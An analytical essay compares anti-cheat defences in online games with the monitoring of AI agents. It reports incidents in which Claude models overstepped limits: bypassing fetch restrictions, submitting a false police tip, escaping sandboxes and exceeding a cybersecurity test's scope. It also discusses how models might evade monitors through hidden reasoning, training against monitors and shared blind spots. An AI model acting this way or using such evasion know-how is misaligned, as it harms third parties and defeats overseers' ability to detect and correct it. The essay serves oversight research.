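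Some of that rebound may not have been real. In August, EA announced that reports against highly skilled players, especially those who spent most of their time in vehicles, had inflated the rate. One account had reported nearly everybody in every match it played. EA now leaves out players who attract reports for a long time but never trigger any other signal and repeatedly pass manual review. According to *Battlefield 6's July Anti-Cheat Rate Peaked at 5.74%* (Kicevski, 2026), the new definition cut the rate for the end of June from 6.59% to 4.62%, removing nearly a third of the matches that EA had considered infected.

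The fall in August is just as hard to attribute. Kicevski's *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%* (2026) reports that the rate reached that low on August 25, but EA didn't announce that it would stop tolerating imitation TPMs until August 28. Strict enforcement therefore cannot have caused the fall, though EA had been showing warnings for weeks and some cheaters may have left early.

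Blocked cheat attempts in *Battlefield 6* rose from 277,649 in July to 327,756 in August (Z0RN, 2026) and 439,945 in September, even though the infection rate was much lower in September than in July. Javelin may have been stopping more cheaters before they could play, or the same cheaters may have been trying more often. *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that EA credited new detections with stabilising the infection rate.

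EA also counts how many cheats and sellers are having trouble, which includes any that have gone offline or warned customers about detection. A seller who posts one warning therefore counts the same as one who has gone out of business. At the end of June, 107 out of 112 were having trouble, according to EA, yet the infection rate was the highest of the year.

Riot's 0.7% and EA's 3.41% could reflect a similar share of cheaters, because Battlefield matches can have many more players. If 0.07% of players cheat, a ten-player match has about a 0.7% chance of containing at least one cheater, while a 64-player match has about a 4.4% chance. EA also counts suspects, whereas Riot bases its breakdown on bans.

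### The systematic review's ratings

Alangari and Alharbi covered 88 papers in their review and rated four kinds of defence:

| Defence | Effectiveness | Risk to privacy and stability | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural detection on the server | High, but reactive | Very low | Bans come late |
| Obfuscation and file checks on the client | Low | Low | The player controls the computer |
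| Kernel drivers | Very high | Very high | Objections to the intrusion |
| Enclaves and similar hardware | High for specific cheats | Low | Too few computers support it |

The top rating for kernel drivers adds little to the evidence from cheat prices, because the review bases that rating partly on Collins and colleagues. The high rating for behavioural detection may be too generous. It draws on academic tests with accuracies above 95%, but detectors that accurate can still make far too many false accusations when cheaters are rare. Alangari and Alharbi acknowledge that companies keep their most advanced work secret, which biases the published research towards prototypes and older systems.

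The table also omits one of the strongest defences, which is to let the server decide what happens in the match. The review's numerical scores come from a master's thesis, *Comparative Study of Anti-cheat Methods in Video Games* (Lehtonen, 2020). Lehtonen rated this defence harder to tamper with than kernel drivers or statistical detection. The scores are one person's judgement, but they support the view that taking an ability away from cheaters is more reliable than trying to catch them using it.

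### Suing the sellers

Legal action has had mixed results. Game companies have mostly argued that a cheat is a derivative work, meaning it builds on the game closely enough to infringe copyright. A court rejected this argument in a 1992 case over the Game Genie, a cheating device for Nintendo's console, because the device contained none of Nintendo's code.

Blizzard, which makes Overwatch, sued the seller Bossland in Germany on similar grounds and lost. It then sued in the United States, where Bossland did not defend itself. The judge awarded Blizzard $8 million, and Bossland shut down.

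Bungie won $6.7 million from Lavi Cheats and also won cases against Veteran Cheats and Ring-1. In its case against Aim Junkies, a judge initially dismissed the copyright claim because Bungie had not shown that the cheat was derived from its game. All four sellers were still in business when Collins and colleagues checked, but only Ring-1 still sold a cheat for Destiny 2.

Collins and colleagues conclude that lawsuits may reduce the supply of cheats for a while but cannot eliminate them. That is fair for the market as a whole, but Bungie did better, since three of the four sellers dropped its game and kept selling cheats for other companies' games. A lawsuit can evidently make one game less attractive to sellers, much as a strong anti-cheat system does.

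A company may also get results without going to court. EA complained to Collective Minds, which makes the Cronus Zen and Strike Pack, controller add-ons that many players use to cheat. *Battlefield 6 Anticheat Push Gets EA Cheat Content Removed From Cronus Zen* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the complaint led to the removal of cheats for EA's games. This approach presumably works best on a manufacturer that also wants to sell to ordinary customers.

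### The defences compared

The table below compares the defences on the four measures of success. It uses uptime as a proxy for how long a cheat works before detection, because companies rarely publish that figure. Companies tend to change several defences at once, so even where affected matches have fallen, a given defence may not have caused the fall.

| Defence | Fewer affected matches | Higher cost to cheaters | Cheats stop working sooner | Few wrongful bans |
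|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server decides what happened | Koskinas says simple exploits are now rare; no figures | No figures | False reports to the server have no effect | Bans nobody |
| Server withholds information | No figures from live matches | No figures | Wallhacks still work but reveal much less | Bans nobody |
| User-mode scanning | No figures | Usually a small effect; Overwatch 2 is an exception | Mean uptime 86.2% in Counter-Strike 2, 73.8% in Overwatch 2 | About 12,000 mistakes in one 2010 incident; no overall rate |
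| Kernel driver | Lower figures in League of Legends after Vanguard, but not directly comparable | Good evidence from cheat prices, though other defences may contribute | Mean uptime from 50% in Valorant to 87.7% in Battlefield 2042 | Riot reports under 1 in 10,000 bans in League of Legends; no outside check |
| Hardware security requirements | No separate figures | DMA equipment costs up to $6,000 | Cheat makers got past some of EA's new measures in about a week | No error rate; some honest players cannot comply |
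| Behavioural detection | Press reports of fewer blatant cheaters in Counter-Strike 2; no company figures | No prices; cautious cheaters give up some advantage | Most effective just after retraining; no durations | Recent detectors flag about 1% to 13% of honest cases, too many for automatic bans |
| Delayed bans and hardware bans | No separate figures | No figures for the cost of returning | Delays should keep a detection useful for longer; no measurements | Neither corrects a mistaken detection |
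| Matching suspects together | No figures for other players' matches | No figures | No figures | Avoids a ban, but the share of innocent suspects is unknown |
| Weakening cheaters and using decoys | Fewer player reports, but Activision was also banning in waves | No figures | Decoys fooled three popular cheats at launch; no later test | No figures |
| Lawsuits | No figures | Sellers have had to pay damages; effect on prices unknown | Three of four sellers stopped offering Destiny 2 cheats | Does not involve banning players |

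## How monitoring an AI agent differs from monitoring a player

A cheater owns the computer, buys a tool to avoid detection and often comes back after a ban. An AI agent normally does none of these things, so a defence that works against players may fail against an agent, or may be unnecessary. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, an independent evaluator, examines how four AI companies use agents internally. It sorts its evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). A developer can limit an agent's opportunities much more than a game company can limit a cheater's, but it knows far less about the agent's motives than a game company knows about a cheater's.

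### Who controls the computer

A player who cheats has full control of the computer that the anti-cheat runs on. An AI agent usually runs on the developer's servers and can use only the files, passwords and network connections that the developer provides. The monitor can run outside the agent's sandbox, with more privilege than the agent, and can start before it. This is a large advantage because an agent can't give false answers to a monitor it can't reach, whereas a kernel cheat can give them to a user-mode scanner.

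The advantage shrinks if the agent gains rights over the system that records it, and it may get those rights without breaking in. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists building internal security infrastructure as a high-risk use of a model inside the company. An agent with that job has permission to change software that monitors may depend on, like the administrator who could edit the backup script. An agent might also start what METR calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Even if the company owned the machines, it would not know there were agents on them to monitor.

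Many agents run on a customer's computers instead. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US military now uses AI models on classified networks, where the developer presumably can't read the logs. Customers differ from cheaters because few of them want an agent to sabotage their work. But neither the developer nor the customer is well placed to monitor the agent alone, because the developer knows the model best and the customer sees what it does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it knows less about how others use its latest model than about its own use. According to a summary by Upstox, Anthropic also admitted that deployments outside the company lack monitoring aimed specifically at sabotage.

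The developer is worst off when somebody else has the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Google warns that if a highly capable model leaks, somebody is more likely to run it without adequate oversight. A game company can keep players without anti-cheat software off its servers, but somebody who has the weights can run the model without the developer's servers.

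### A complete record

A game server receives the player's inputs and little else, so the game company can't tell whether the player is using a second computer or why they looked at a wall. By contrast, an AI developer can record everything an agent reads and every command it runs. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search it for signs of a harmful plan.

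However, owning the machine does not guarantee that the record exists. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the filters and the logging on platforms where outside contractors talked to Anthropic's models. The filters were off for 11 months.

A busy company may also record far more than people can read, so it must rely on other models to pick out what matters. Even a complete record may be hard to interpret. If an agent adds a small flaw to a program, the log will contain the exact lines it added, but the harm may depend on how another team uses the program months later. And a model may reach a decision without writing down its reasons.

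### Running the same task again

A developer can restore the files to their earlier state and give the same task to a fresh copy of the agent, which has no memory of the first run, whereas a player who repeats a match remembers the first one.

Rerunning a task helps the developer find behaviour that appears only sometimes. If an agent sabotages a task in 10% of runs, 30 reruns have about a 96% chance of including at least one case. If it does so in 0.1% of runs, the chance is only about 3%. The developer can also change one detail, such as whether the agent can access a valuable password, and compare the results.

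Reruns are less useful when the task involves a live website or a customer's data, which the developer may be unable to restore. The agent may also recognise the rerun as a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "situational awareness" for an AI system's ability to use information about itself, how people can modify it, or its surroundings, including that it is being tested.

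*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an "agentic insider threat", an agent that acts against human intentions because of a fault in its training, with no outside attacker involved. The survey argues that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, because by definition it behaves correctly in tests and differently afterwards. Real agents may not fit this definition exactly. An agent that can't reliably tell tests from real work has to behave well in both or risk being caught. The developer can make tests harder to tell from real work by building them from records of real tasks.

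### Training against the monitor

A game company can't change what a player wants. A developer can retrain a model that misbehaves, which might remove the cause of the problem. But if the developer uses the monitor's verdicts as part of the training, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead:

1. The model attempts many tasks, and the monitor scores each attempt.
2. Training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely and the kinds that scored badly less likely.
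3. The model can improve its score by giving up the violation or by committing it in a way that the monitor misses. Training rewards both.

Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 11% of its tasks, and the monitor detects it in 10% of tasks and misses it in 1%. After training, the monitor detects no shortcuts. The true rate might now be zero, but it might still be 1%, or as high as 11% if the model has learned to disguise every shortcut. The monitor's figures would be the same in all three cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that penalising attempts to evade oversight can produce a model whose outputs evade monitoring.

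Cheat developers learn what a detector misses, but they have to pay for the experiments and may wait days for a ban. A model can learn what a monitor misses during training, when the AI developer pays for the experiments and the model gets a score on every attempt. This is probably the most serious disadvantage in monitoring AI agents that has no close parallel in games.

The developer can keep one monitor out of training and use it only to measure the result, for the same reason that Riot delays some bans. But if the developer trains ten versions and releases the one that the reserved monitor flags least, that choice also favours versions that evade the monitor.

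Withdrawing a model avoids the problem. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a related decision to keep a powerful model from the public. But a company can still use such a model internally, and withdrawing one that customers already depend on would be much more expensive.

### More capable agents with more to do

Playing too well can be evidence of cheating because game companies know roughly what a person can do. Developers want agents to work better and faster than people, so exceptional performance is not a warning sign. An agent that is more capable than its monitor could also do harm that the monitor fails to detect, such as adding a subtle error to a long mathematical argument.

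Both differences make the overseer's job harder, although checking work is sometimes easier than doing it. For example, a monitor can notice that a program sends data to an unapproved address without understanding the whole program.

An agent is also harder to monitor than a player because it can take a wider range of permitted actions. A Valorant player can move, aim, shoot and use a few abilities, and the server can check each action against fixed rules. An agent that can run code can do most of what a programmer can, so the monitor has no short list of impossible moves to reject. It has to judge actions by the purpose of the task, since deleting a folder may be exactly what the user asked for or may be sabotage.

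A developer has more choice about what an agent can do than a game company has about what a player can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of an AI system's environment that affect the risk of losing control of it: how critical the connected systems are, what resources and channels the AI can reach, and which actions it has permission to take. A shooter has to let its players aim, but a company can deny an invoice-sorting agent internet access and permission to run code. Such an agent might be easier to monitor than a player, though a general programming agent needs much more freedom to be useful.

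### The cost of one failure

Suppose a monitor has the same chance, d, of catching each violation, and the company stops the offender after the first catch. On average, (1 − d)/d violations will succeed before then.

| Chance of catching each violation | Chance that the first one succeeds | Average number that succeed before a catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
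| 99% | 1% | 0.01 |

Even the top row is tolerable for a game, because the cheater spoils nine matches and then loses the account, about what Riot reports for League of Legends. If one violation by an agent did as much harm as 10,000 spoiled matches, a monitor that caught 99% of attempts would still allow an average of about 100 matches' worth of harm per attempt, more than ten times the harm done by the cheater.

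Some failures might leave no chance to respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses a similar definition and notes that this could happen by accident or by intention. A game company can refund lost ranking points, but no similar remedy would be available after a loss of control.

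Most violations would be far less serious, and a major one would probably take several steps, such as finding a password, copying data and hiding the copy. Each step gives the monitor another chance to catch the agent. If a plan has five steps and the monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each, the plan succeeds only about 3% of the time. But the chances may not be independent. If the monitor misses the first step because it doesn't inspect a certain tool, it will also miss the other four if they use the same tool.

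### Copies that share a fault

Players differ from one another, whereas a company may run thousands of copies of one model. If one copy tends to act in a way that the monitor misses, the others probably do too. If the same model is also the monitor, it may fail to notice its own mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that a single model writes, defends and tests. Normally a reviewer may catch what a programmer overlooked, but these stages share blind spots, so a flaw that gets past one is likely to get past all of them. If the model were scheming, a copy acting as monitor might also deliberately ignore violations.

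However, shared faults can make problems easier to find. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if every employer chose staff with the same algorithm, discrimination may be easier to detect and remove than if outcomes resulted from many algorithms interacting. Similarly, if one copy of a model commits sabotage, the developer has good reason to suspect every copy, whereas catching one cheater gives little reason to suspect the next player.

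The developer can also combine weak evidence from many runs. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent runs. In 100,000 runs, a harmless model would trigger about 100 flags, and a model that commits a violation in one run in 1,000 would trigger about 190. If the false flags are independent, chance would rarely push the harmless model's total above 130. The developer could therefore tell from 190 flags that something was wrong, even though more than half of them were false.

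This wouldn't work for a model that commits one violation in 100,000 runs, because the expected total would rise only from 100 to 101. The developer also needs an accurate false positive rate, which is hard to measure without a similar model known to be harmless.

Anthropic distinguishes between a model with coherent misaligned goals, which would pursue them consistently across many kinds of interaction, and one with context-dependent misalignment, which would pursue a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations. In the second case, evidence from millions of ordinary runs may reveal little about how the model behaves in those situations.

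### An adversary that may not exist

Game companies know that cheaters exist, so if a new detector found none in a popular shooter, its engineers would conclude that it was broken. But a developer whose monitor finds no scheming can't tell whether the model is harmless or the monitor has missed something.

Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some consider catastrophic outcomes plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. Those who rely on monitoring are assuming that it works well enough to do this.

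A model could develop a harmful aim that nobody intended if training rewards an imperfect substitute for what the developer wanted, or if the model draws the wrong general lesson from its examples. Anthropic's description of sabotage covers models that pursue dangerous goals, whether persistently or occasionally, and models that make innocent mistakes when the stakes are high. Innocent mistakes are much easier for a monitor to catch because the agent has no reason to hide them.

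### What an agent can learn about its monitor

Cheat sellers learn from their customers' bans. An agent that starts each task without any memory of earlier ones learns nothing from a blocked attempt, so the developer may be able to use the same monitor for longer. This helps the overseer, but an agent could still learn about its monitor in other ways:

- Its training data may include articles about monitoring methods or logs of earlier blocked attempts.
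- It may keep notes from one task to the next.
- During its work, it may come across the monitor's code, or messages from other agents about what the monitor flagged.

A developer can restrict most of these, whereas a game company can't stop cheaters from sharing information on a forum. Public writing about monitors is harder to keep out of training data. Cheaters can adapt within days, but a model without lasting memory would therefore adapt mainly when its developer trained a new version, which might know considerably more about the monitor than the last one did.

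### Price, bans and deterrence

Cheat prices gave some of the best outside evidence about which game defences worked. An agent does not buy a tool to evade its monitor, so there is no market price to use as a measure of the monitor's strength. A developer could instead measure how long skilled testers take to defeat the monitor, which is close to the test that Collberg and colleagues proposed. However, the result would depend on the testers and might overstate the monitor's strength if the agent was more capable than they were.

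Banning a model also differs from banning a player. A banned cheater can return, but withdrawing a model stops every copy the developer controls. The developer also loses a useful model, while a game company loses only one customer. The replacement model may have the same fault if the developer trains it in a similar way.

A threat can deter only someone who knows about it and cares about the loss. Nobody knows whether a particular model would treat retraining or withdrawal as a loss. Even a model that did might have little to lose if its developer was about to replace it anyway. Deterrence is more relevant when a person directs the AI to do harm, because that person has money, a job and perhaps their freedom at stake.

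Even if deterrence worked on a scheming model, the model could still be dangerous. A cheater who plays honestly for fear of a ban does no damage to the game, but a model that behaved well only for fear of detection could build an excellent record and then cause harm once it was able to disable the monitor. Anthropic considers the possibility that a model decides it can't risk detection, and so does nothing harmful or acts only in ways that stay unnoticed for months. It thinks this is very unlikely in current models without earlier failures that would give a warning.

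### Does the comparison mislead?

A sceptic could say that anti-cheat companies solved a problem most AI developers don't have. Most developers own the computers their AI runs on, so they don't need kernel drivers or security chips to get reliable data from them. A model may not be motivated by money or winning, and may not be an adversary. A developer who took the comparison seriously might spend heavily on looking for cheating that isn't happening, treat ordinary mistakes as deliberate, and neglect dangers that games never had, such as teaching a model to conceal its behaviour.

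The sceptic could add that game companies accept thousands of spoiled matches, so their experience can't show how to reach the reliability a dangerous agent would require. Hedden and Raghavan give a reason to take such doubts seriously. Critics of using one hiring algorithm everywhere often compare it to planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy, but several common objections failed when Hedden and Raghavan analysed them formally.

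Many of the useful lessons from games apply even when an agent has no hostile intent. Pistillo and colleagues treat AI models as insiders, meaning that the models have authorised access and could use it to cause harm. Official US definitions of insider risk include unwitting harm. Keeping a password out of an agent's reach protects against a careless agent as well as a scheming one. False alarms outnumber real violations when violations are rare, whatever their cause. Training can also favour behaviour that a monitor misses, even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

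The reply works well for measures that restrict access and for the statistics of rare violations, but it fails for measures that depend on cheaters' money or their attachment to an account. It also doesn't answer the objection about reliability, because a monitor that would be excellent for a game could still be far too weak for an agent with access to critical systems.

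## Published experience with monitoring AI agents, compared with games

In 2026, several AI agents took unauthorised actions on real computer systems, and the organisations testing them published investigations. These investigations, along with experiments on monitors, allow a first comparison with games, though the evidence is much thinner than it is for games. Most of it comes from Anthropic investigating its own models, and many of the incidents happened in tests with some safeguards deliberately switched off.

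### Taking away internet access

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on their own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

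In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. On July 18 the model reached a police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted an invented tip. A list of forbidden actions, like a list of vulnerable drivers, covers only the dangers somebody has already thought of.

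Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This resembles a game server withholding an opponent's position. An agent that cannot reach the police website cannot submit a tip, even if its instructions don't forbid it.

Restricting access has limits for agents, as it does in games. Anthropic had to move some public evaluations offline or stop running them. Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the unintended actions also occurred in internal use, which the restriction on evaluations does not cover. An agent doing research for an employee may still need the web, just as a player needs to see opponents in plain view.

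Some earlier incidents are stronger evidence for removing access. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration error. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

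The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, deliberately connected its own cybersecurity test to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of the 43 runs (about 21%) and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

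The configuration error resembles the firmware flaw that Riot found, in which computers reported a protection as active when it was not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if somebody leaves the connection open by mistake, whereas a false claim that the model has no internet access may lead it to doubt that anything it finds online is real.

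A sandbox can also fail when its settings are correct. Anthropic mentions OpenAI's disclosure that its models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. Overall, the AI evidence supports the lesson from games that removing an ability is safer than monitoring its use, provided the company checks that the ability is gone.

### How long detection took

Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police roughly nine days later. The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic contacted them. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, so the spam label did more to limit the harm than Anthropic's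 monitoring did.

Riot also waits before banning a cheater, but it does so on purpose, after identifying the cheater. Anthropic had not noticed anything, so in Riot's terms, most of the delay was time to detection rather than time to action.

Games have an advantage here because players who lose to an opponent with inhuman aim can report it immediately. These reports gave Valve a second source of cases alongside VACnet. By contrast, someone reading a tip with the name and contact fields left blank would have little reason to suspect that an AI model had sent it. One of the four cybersecurity incidents dated from January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

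Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works better for catching game cheaters than harmful agents, because cheaters repeat their behavior. If a company reviews a random 5% of matches, it has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one of a cheater's 100 matches. If an agent does something harmful in a single run, a random 5% sample of runs has only a 5% chance of including it.

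Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person if a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. Unlike a delayed ban, this stops the agent immediately. Anthropic's choice fits the earlier inference that a developer should rarely wait when an agent could do lasting harm, but it doesn't show how well the classifier works.

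For training, Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Riot delays some bans for a similar reason.

The new monitors have mostly been tested on past incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that, in the company's own tests, Anthropic's tools blocked all the actions described in October. In September, Anthropic said its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the cybersecurity incidents. The classifiers that protect Claude Fable 5 against misuse for hacking would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic had studied in depth, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. But Anthropic already knew about these cases when it built some of the tools. VACnet also did best against cheats it had just learned to recognise, so the results probably overstate how well the monitors will handle new cases.

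### Visible reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, and a monitor can read it as well as their actions. However, the monitored model produces this text itself, much as a cheater's computer produces the data sent to the game server.

In one of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while publishing malicious software that 15 real systems installed. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation. By September, the company had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

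Anthropic reached this view partly by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with changed evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the results of individual actions to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

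Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. The monitors caught the other incidents in the test but missed this one, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

This supports the game lesson that a monitor should not rely on the suspect's own account. But cheaters modify a game client deliberately to send false data, whereas Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal evidence. It attributes the model's statements to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing. A model's reasoning can apparently mislead a monitor even if the model is not trying to deceive anyone.

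A model may also need to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, so hiding that reasoning could make it fail, whereas a game cheater loses nothing by sending the server a false position. The model's written reasoning should therefore be better evidence than a game client's report, at least on difficult tasks.

AI models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures from AISI's December study. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve problems that would take the student at most about 6 minutes.

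AISI also told models to leave specified information out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The study does not measure how often models leave information out without being told to.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they do write. Models reasoned better without writing as they became better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes to their design. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks, and training on text written by other models could both increase models' control over what they write. Wang and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to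 monitor through their written reasoning, though they call both measures imperfect.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the second measure. It compared 12 models on six tests in which a monitor had to infer something about a model's behaviour from its reasoning alone. The relationship between a model's control over its reasoning and the monitor's success varied with the test and the kind of control, so a model that controls its text well is not always harder to monitor.

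*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats chain-of-thought monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each with its own indicator. The last condition is that the monitor catches the harm, which can fail because the monitor is weak or colludes with the model. If several indicators show a problem, monitoring first failed at the earliest broken condition. Measuring the conditions separately seems sensible, because a better monitor cannot recover reasoning that the model never wrote down.

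A monitor that judged only an agent's actions and ignored its reasoning would work more like a game server. AISI tested such a monitor by asking models to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI identifies only by a code name. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

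Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. The 45% excludes those runs, so the model escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off and asked it to escape, so the result measures what the model could do rather than what it would do in ordinary work.

A monitor usually cannot calculate whether an agent's action is legitimate, as a game server can for a shot, and AISI's results show that actions alone can be poor evidence. The AI evidence therefore supports distrusting the agent's own account but contradicts the idea that an overseer can do without it.

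Developers can also damage this evidence by accident. Anthropic found that configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on the model's reasoning. It tries hard to avoid this because models might learn to hide their real reasoning.

In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) assessed how AI oversight might change, drawing on 25 expert interviews, published research and internal analysis. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

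### Looking inside the model

A developer can also examine the calculations inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic's interpretability team said in December 2026 that monitors based on these calculations were running in production but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A kernel driver is the obvious comparison from games, where much of the difficulty is getting a true view of the computer's memory. Once the anti-cheat software has that view, it can often recognise a cheat by its signature.

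A developer running its own model has the opposite problem from a game company. The developer can record every number the model calculates, and the model normally cannot tamper with the recording. But the developer does not fully understand what the numbers represent, so it has no equivalent of a reliable cheat signature for detecting deception.

Anthropic's investigation of the Mythos 5 incident shows how limited this evidence can be. Analyses of the model's internal state weakly suggested that some of its statements did not match that state, or were more confident than it justified. In another incident, the analyses weakly suggested that an unnamed research model had rationalised the evidence so it could continue its task. These findings were consistent with the results of the reruns, but would have been a poor basis for a verdict by themselves.

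The AI evidence contradicts any assumption that deeper access automatically makes detection reliable, but it does not show that internal monitors are useless. It would be useful to measure how many violations they catch that other monitors miss, and how often they flag harmless work. Without those figures, there is nothing to compare with Riot's evidence that its driver nearly closed off one method of cheating.

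### Volume and human review

Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents shows how much material a monitor may have to cover. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. It found three incidents but missed another set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. The mistake was in choosing which transcripts to examine, much like the bug that let some Counter-Strike cheaters avoid VACnet's check.

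After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search:

1. A first scan covered about 481 million transcripts, looking for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

At ten minutes each, reading all 9.2 million transcripts would take about 1.5 million hours, or roughly 770 years for one full-time reviewer, so Anthropic had little choice but to use a model. The reviewer was a Claude model checking the work of other Claude models, so it may have shared their blind spots.

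The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million if each run counts as one transcript. By comparison, Riot's figures suggest that about one player in 1,400 is cheating in an average match. The first scan looked for internet access, which may be legitimate, rather than wrongdoing, so the 1.9% is not a false positive rate.

Suppose the second stage wrongly flagged one innocent transcript in 10,000. It would produce about 920 false flags alongside the seven real runs, so less than 1% of the flags would be correct. That precision would be too low to justify automatic bans in a game. It might be acceptable here, because a person could check all 920 in about 150 hours and nobody would be punished because of a mistaken flag.

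The count of seven also covers only the severe cases that Anthropic found, so it provides little information about milder ones. Anthropic discovered the false police tip 19 days after publishing the results of this search.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, reports figures for less severe behaviour. The company's monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in less than 0.01% of its responses, and clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002%. These rates count only what the monitor detected and do not include its false positives.

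The table shows how such rates could affect reviewers if the published limits are the true rates and the monitor catches 90% of violations. The false positive rates are invented.

| Behaviour | False positive rate | Correct flags per million responses | False flags per million responses | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting round restrictions | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
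| Getting round restrictions | 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Clear dishonesty | 0.1% | 1.8 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Clear dishonesty | 0.001% | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |

The base-rate problem therefore applies to agents at least as strongly as to players. The most serious violations are probably the rarest, so a monitor for them needs an extremely low false positive rate or a second check that uses few resources.

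Human reviewers can be the weak point in that second check. Anthropic also uses automated monitors to find faulty training environments, such as tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. By spring 2026, it was creating environments faster than it could vet them. People had to judge each flagged case, and some dismissed correct flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in use longer.

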